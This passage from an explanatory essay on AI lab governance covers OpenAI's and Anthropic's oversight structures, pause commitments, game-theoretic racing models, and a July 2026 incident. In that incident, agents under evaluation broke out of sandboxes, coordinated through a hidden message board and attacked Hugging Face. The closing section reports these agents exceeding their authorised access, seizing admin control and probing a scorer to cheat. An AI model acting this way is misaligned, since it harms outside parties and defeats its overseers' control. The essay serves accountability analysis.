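- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It has a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, and it can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director must sit only on the Foundation's board.
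- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The first condition is weaker than it looks because it excludes greed as a motive but doesn't exclude any particular decision. A director who believes that delay would give a more reckless rival the lead can vote to move quickly on the ground that doing so serves the mission. The condition also depends heavily on how the mission is worded, and Mint reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

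### Directors who oversee themselves

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, but the way it ended seems to support Weissman's view.

Court testimony from May 2026 is better evidence against his view. The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used its powers. A company that accepts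 a short delay might still resist one that costs it a large share of a year's revenue.

Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board until 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, became the second. According to the OpenAI Report Card (2026), a campaign page critical of OpenAI, this met the attorneys general's condition about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, so if the Foundation voted on whether to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the voters would be deciding on their own dismissal.

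The Foundation also has a great deal to lose, since its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Stopping an important model could wipe out more money than most charities ever spend, some of it meant for curing diseases. The rule against weighing shareholders' interests should cover the Foundation's own shares, but directors may find them hard to ignore.

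A shortage of staff may matter more from day to day. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The committee can only halt work it knows about, and OpenAI hasn't said whether, before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, anyone had told the committee about their earlier escapes from test environments.

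### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, but the restructuring stands.

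Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk does own a rival laboratory, but his motives are not evidence about whether the charity kept its promises. The case mainly illustrates how hard it is for a private person, even a wealthy founder, to hold a charity to its mission.

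The attorneys general are better placed. They supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted their consent, so they could obtain conditions in return. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a company and change its conduct, but it usually comes too late to stop the decision that prompted it.

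### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promise to benefit humanity. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over worries about safety, is also a public benefit corporation, but it gave outsiders the job of guarding its mission. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, began with five trustees, one of them Christiano. They had no financial stake in the company, and trustees choose their own successors. The Trust's appointments to Anthropic's board include Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The Trust can now elect or remove a majority of the directors, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

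This arrangement avoids the two conflicts of interest at OpenAI, since the trustees don't sit on the company's board or profit when its shares rise. But the Trust does not run the company's daily operations. To stop a training run, it would have to persuade or replace the directors it appointed, who would then have to overrule the chief executive, and this could take longer than the run itself.

Stockholders can also override the Trust. Anthropic said when it announced the Trust that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable, because nobody elects the trustees and they might make bad choices. But stockholders who were tired of caution could use the same power.

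Who holds the votes therefore matters. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 gave Dario Amodei and his six co-founders 50.1% of all votes through a special class of stock. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet each own about a tenth of the company and hold large blocks of non-voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If the old failsafe still applies and counts all votes together, a supermajority to override the Trust would need votes from both the founders and other shareholders.

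So new shareholders cannot vote the Trust away, but they can put pressure on it in other ways. If its directors dismissed Amodei, the share price would react within minutes, and much of the staff's wealth would rise or fall with it. Amazon and Alphabet could, without any votes, offer jobs and computing power to anyone who left, as Microsoft did in 2023.

The listing also made it easier to take Anthropic's directors to court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the wider public, can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with the public good. They need 2% of the shares in a private company, but in a listed one $2 million worth is enough, an amount many investment funds could afford. They would have trouble winning, however, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. Experts quoted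 in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* also think the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure the benefit it brings.

### Testing the power to say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a way to check whether arrangements like these amount to control. By control they mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still helps, and that they must answer for it if they don't. They want every laboratory to answer three questions in public:

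1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable when it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems are developing new ones too quickly for people to review them?

An adequate answer to each must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has yet used or tested the stop, the answer may say so instead. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the test, but its requirements are easy to judge on their merits.

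OpenAI does fairly well on the first half of the first question. Kolter is named, and the committee has had its authority since September 2024 and has formally requested a delay twice. The answer is still incomplete because outsiders cannot check which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. The committee's power is also clearest over releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI does worse on the second half because it has not disclosed who answers for each decision to go ahead. Anthropic's trustees are also named, but the Trust is not known to have used its strongest power, removing a director.

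Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described anyone outside it who could stop anything. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. ITPro describes deep access and public reports, but mentions no power to halt a model. The attorneys general have more power to act but far less access, so they are less well placed to see a problem early.

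On the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Laboratories should also state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step begins. A part-time committee could then compare the two times to see whether it was falling behind, and it would not have to argue for a pause each time. A gap between the times would not prove that a model is dangerous, since a review's length does not determine its quality.

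The 2023 crisis reveals a weakness in the fourth requirement. The old board publicly used its power to stop, and the decision lasted five days. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors carried on. They should also ask whether it would hold if the staff and the largest investor objected.

### Whether naming one person hides institutional failure

One objection to demanding a named person, rather than a committee or a job title, is that large failures are rarely one person's fault. Naming one manager as responsible for the last sailing of the Herald of Free Enterprise would not have made the ferry company any less careless, and might have made things worse by giving the company a scapegoat. Dennis Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top also applies here.

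Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the name is meant to keep responsibility for a decision from being lost in a committee, not to make one person take the blame for the whole institution's failure. Their proposed record would also show who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, whether anyone could still have undone the decision and what happened afterwards. If things went badly wrong, a public review would examine both the decision and the conditions in which the person made it. It would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, so that someone who weighed the warnings properly and was unlucky could defend it.

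They concede that this doesn't remove the difficulty. People too exposed to blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, and some failures can't be traced to one decision or person, however good the records are. Their reply is convincing for a decision such as a release, which somebody clearly makes on a particular day, but less so for a series of small choices about test environments and monitoring, each of which looked minor to the person who made it.

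Kolter is the obvious person at OpenAI to name as responsible for a release, but he is a part-time director who depends on the company for information and staff. Blaming him alone for a bad release would let off the executives who prepared it. A fairer record would name both the executive who approved the release and the director who could have blocked it, and list what each knew at the time.

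## Anthropic's promise to pause: what one laboratory can do in a race

Directors can delay a model more easily if the company has already promised to delay in such a case. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy set out capability levels and the safety and security measures each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes Anthropic's commitment to pause development if those measures were not ready. For example, if a model became able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it against theft and misuse before continuing development.

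A company that decides in advance when to pause does not yet know how much money the pause will cost, so it can judge the danger more clearly. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy the idea, and to some extent they did. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

### How Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which it said kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, the company also confirmed that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause when development ran ahead of its safety measures. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

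Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, it argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*), and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Second, Anthropic said that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.

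The political reason is the better excuse for changing course, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could foresee competition more easily than it could foresee how little interest governments would take in turning such promises into law. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether the earlier commitments had ever meant that one company would pause alone. One quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed" and mentioned no exception for cases where rivals carried on. But the same explanation treated changes in public policy as the main goal and discussed escape clauses. By 2025 the policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would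 then be small.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A company may revise a voluntary policy, and it would be foolish to follow a bad one strictly. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when the company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one because that had become the case. People now have less reason to rely on its future promises.

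### Pacing instead of pausing

Seven months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In September he cited the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He thought recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

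He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He also defended his earlier lack of interest in a pause, arguing that the models of 2023 could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considered current models worth studying and believed that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable for safety research but weaker for institutions, since legislatures and regulators could have used the extra years after 2023 to prepare.

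On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Two critical outlets published the fullest summaries, Hot Air in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

1. *Risk assessment.* A developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, rather than only before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
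2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier laboratory would have to admit them, as Anthropic had already agreed to do.
4. *Speed limits on recursive self-improvement.* A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
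5. *Pacing the frontier.* The government would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also held that a company that obeyed the new law should remain liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

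The fourth principle drew the most technical criticism. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. He seems right that a wait alone would not prevent this. A wait gives people time to find a problem, but someone must also have the power to act on it. Under Amodei's scheme, that power comes from the second and fifth principles.

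### What six weeks amounts to

Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed for the law.

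He argued that six weeks is substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own speed. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company lost six weeks of a year completely, it could make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it had recently made in 92. The delay also affects only pretraining, so work on existing models can continue.

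Outsiders can't easily check the delay. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. On LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs. However, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would expose it to lawsuits. This makes it likely that the delay is real, but doesn't show how much progress Anthropic gave up.

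The delay closely resembles what the 2023 promise required. Amodei wrote that Anthropic waited because it wanted better alignment and security than it had. The company had dropped the obligation to do this in February but still waited in November, so its conduct may be better than its policy. But if Anthropic starts training in January with its safety work unfinished, nobody will be able to say it has broken a commitment.

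### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limit

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of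 its production engineering projects during a security drive.

OpenAI says that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", though it remained one of the leading companies. But a company has selfish reasons to fix agents that attack strangers, just as an airline has selfish reasons to ground a plane with a cracked wing. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory will slow down for the public's sake when doing so is against its own interests.

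On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people themselves became more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The main test for the first would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in 2023 that developers might agree to cap how much frontier capability grew each year.

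OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit based mainly on perplexity might therefore miss the abilities that people worry about most.

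Constantin observes that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman himself called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Amodei's proposal is more developed, since it at least gives a government agency the power to say no.

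### Two games

Whether a laboratory should slow down alone depends on what it expects its rivals to do and on what it would gain by racing against a rival that had slowed. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, makes the second point easy to see. Suppose two laboratories can each slow or race. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for one of them.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
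|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race, first game | 4 | 2 |
| Race, second game | 2.5 | 2 |

In both games, the laboratories do better if both slow (3 each) than if both race (2 each), and a laboratory does worst if it slows alone. The games differ only in how much a laboratory gains by racing while its rival slows. The lead it gains is valuable in the first game but worth less in the second, perhaps because racing still risks a disaster that would hurt the winner too.

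Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. The average payoff from slowing is then 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. In the first game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff from racing is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. This is always 1 more than the payoff from slowing, so a laboratory that cares only about these payoffs will race even if it is certain that its rival will slow.

In the second game, racing yields 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Slowing yields 1 + 2*p*, so it is better when *p* is above two thirds. Each laboratory's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other will slow, slowing yields 2 and racing 2.25, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. If evaluators inside each laboratory raise that confidence to 90%, slowing yields 2.8 and racing 2.45, so verification alone is enough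 to make slowing the better choice.

In the first game it does not, at least if the laboratories play only once. If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to race from then on if it catches the other racing. Cheating then earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while slowing earns 3 in every round. Slowing does at least as well as cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one half. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that chance must be at least about 71%. Verification therefore helps in the first game by catching cheating quickly. But the threat has no effect in the last round, and a laboratory that believes its next model will settle the contest may think it is in the last round. At that point only an outside penalty can make slowing the better choice. A law that reduced the racing laboratory's payoff by more than 1 would do so whatever the rival did.

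Kaplan's remark about competitors blazing ahead fits either game, because slowing down alone is a mistake in both. To tell the games apart, one would have to ask a laboratory whether it would slow down if it knew that everyone else would. If it would, it owes its rivals proof of its own conduct and should ask them for the same. If it would not, its calls for voluntary coordination are empty, and it should support a law with penalties.

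Amodei's position is harder to classify because he gives three reasons against a full pause. Only one, that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, depends on rivals. The other two, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even if every country stopped. Mowshowitz, in his review of the second essay, wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether competition keeps Anthropic from stopping or whether it would rather continue in any case.

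Verification is also proving harder than the September essay suggested. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes developing technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. It also argues that any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories, which slowing alone does in both games.

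### Racing to the precipice

In the games above, a laboratory either slows or races. In Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team instead chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Each team also has a fixed level of skill, and the team with the highest skill minus caution builds the first powerful AI. The winner's caution is the probability that this AI is safe, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

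A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by *d*, and the enmity between them is *e*. If the leader's caution is *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own caution to just under *s* − *d*, and winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore better whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the most caution the leader can take without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's caution can be at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its caution, and the chance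 of disaster drops to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that greater enmity and additional teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that information increases it too. In one example, two teams have full enmity, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a caution of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, the leader's caution equals its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. The teams are safer without the information because a team that might be well ahead has less reason to take risks than one that knows the race is close.

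This finding concerns information about the teams' skill. An embedded evaluator who confirms that a rival is keeping to an agreed level of caution provides a different kind of information, which the model leaves out because its teams can't make agreements. The finding therefore doesn't clearly count against embedded evaluators. It is a stronger objection to OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores over time, because scores showing a competitor that it was only slightly behind could encourage it to take less care. But the scores would also help to police a common limit, so whether publishing them is wise depends on whether the laboratories agree on one.

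The model leaves out a great deal, including governments, customers and the possibility that caution makes a product better. It also assumes a single winner. But it explains why Amodei wants both a slowdown and continued limits on chip exports to China. With a larger lead over Chinese companies, American companies can be more cautious. The same reasoning suggests that the heads of the laboratories could make everyone safer by minding less if a rival wins.

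### Someone else will build it anyway

Anthropic's case for staying in the race rests partly on the old excuse that somebody else will do the work if you don't. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons for this reason. Glover took the argument seriously, since if the weapons will exist either way, the scientist's refusal does not by itself save anyone. But he thought people who use the argument tend to overlook side effects, such as the influence of a refusal on others.

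He distinguished it from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Suppose a hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers who each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers lose their lunch. Small contributions add up, so nobody may count his own as zero. Anthropic's old footnote about the small extra risk "attributable" to the company comes close to this mistake if several laboratories use the same reasoning at once.

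Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic if things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the most advanced AI quickly, and only 60% when anyone else does. The figures are his illustrations, not Anthropic's estimates. The excuse for continuing requires that a good outcome be more likely if Anthropic builds the AI than if a competitor does.

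First, somebody else has to be likely enough to build it. Let *q* be the chance that another company goes ahead if Anthropic stops, and suppose for simplicity that things certainly go well if nobody builds it. The chance of a good outcome if Anthropic stops is then 0.6*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 0.4*q*, which is below 80% only if *q* is above one half. With OpenAI, Google and several others in the race, *q* is probably well above one half if Anthropic stops alone. It would be far lower if the leading companies stopped together.

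Second, Anthropic's participation has to make things better, even though Anthropic may not win. If it has an even chance of winning, the chance of a good outcome is 70% with its participation and 60% without it. But its participation also makes the other laboratories hurry. If they would be careful enough without Anthropic to raise that 60% to 70%, the advantage disappears. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field but doesn't say by how much.

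Amodei's answer is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic's good practices spread to its rivals. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is a public example. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then leading two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the first does not justify the second if its best practices are still inadequate. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can influence its rivals without being in first place. His reply seems to me a strong objection to Anthropic's speed, but a weaker one to its existence.

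Other philosophers think responsibility depends on more than a calculation of outcomes. In a 1973 example, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons and knows that a more zealous man will take the job if he refuses. Williams thought George could have good reason to refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. This argument is persuasive for an engineer deciding where to work, but less so for a laboratory if its withdrawal really would make a catastrophe much more likely for everyone else.

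Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. Each laboratory can say that if it paused, the others would go ahead. This excuse may be true for each of them, but only because all of them are ready to act on it. Together they have no such excuse, so each still has a duty to help bring about an agreement.

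Even when sound, the excuse that rivals would continue anyway only frees a laboratory from the duty to stop alone. A laboratory that stays in the race because it is safer than its rivals has to remain safer, or the excuse no longer holds. It has to keep checking whether they would in fact go ahead, and give outsiders the evidence. It must also support limits that would bind everyone, since its excuse was that others were free to continue. The excuse does not cancel blame for harm already done, as Dennis Thompson argued about public officials.

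### Whether the laboratories may ask for restraint

Critics of the two essays doubt that companies in this position should be asking anyone else to slow down, and their simplest charge is self-interest. Anthropic sold shares to the public eleven days before the second essay, and the share price rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Tech Trenches thinks the warnings come suspiciously close to launches and share sales, but it concedes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that the technology investor Gavin Baker called Amodei's proposals both surely sincere and good for his business. They could well be both. A motive gives outsiders a reason to check a claim carefully, but the claim may still be true.

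Regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them, is a more serious worry because it concerns what the rules would do. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has repeatedly made this charge, and he and the investor Bill Gurley say that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. Testing and waiting periods also cost a newcomer a larger share of its money than they cost Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion. Olson adds that sceptics point to many financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, Anthropic's preferred evaluator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

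The proposal partly addresses the danger of regulatory capture. It would apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier, so a small company building ordinary products would be exempt, and a government could choose the testers. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, goes further and wants a public oversight body with its own money and experts. She suggests that much of the mistrust would disappear if a government called for the slowdown itself. Her remedy suits the complaint well, since the danger of capture is a reason to keep companies from writing and enforcing the rules but doesn't justify having no rules.

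The remaining charge is hypocrisy. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay, and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both leading companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Philosophers such as G. A. Cohen have argued that people can lose the standing to condemn others for things they also do themselves. But Amodei is mostly asking for a rule that would bind his own company too, rather than condemning others. Similarly, a country can honestly propose mutual disarmament while keeping its weapons until the others agree.

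It could not honestly do so while working to defeat the treaty. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that Anthropic has used its influence to support only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language about state laws.

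Amodei now says that getting as much of his five principles as possible into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock doesn't believe him and suggests a fair test, in which somebody writes the strong federal bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill.

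## The Hugging Face breach: who answers when AI agents do harm

In July 2026, OpenAI had to answer for harm after AI agents it was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, running programs and acting on the results with little human direction. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone, so it is not obvious who is to blame.

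### What happened

There are three main accounts of the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report that the company released the same day, 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also published that day, covers what the agents did and why. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which sits under the United Nations, published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures and on METR, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm their accounts.

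OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages and then a way onto the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

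Between 11 and 13 July the agents obtained Hugging Face's passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models. On 19 July agents also gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

People at OpenAI had several chances to see this coming, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report:

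- *Late May.* An internal team saw an agent using a message board during training, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- *5 July.* After the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July.

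Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, when OpenAI had not yet recognised its part in it. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

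Disclosing in one day was quick, but the signs from May and June should have led OpenAI to the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, yet responders had identified a message board eight days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes some of them could have prompted an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing why they didn't.

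### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause of the attack, but METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answers to their exercises but believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly. Because it didn't, attacking another company did not even improve their scores. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive METR found.

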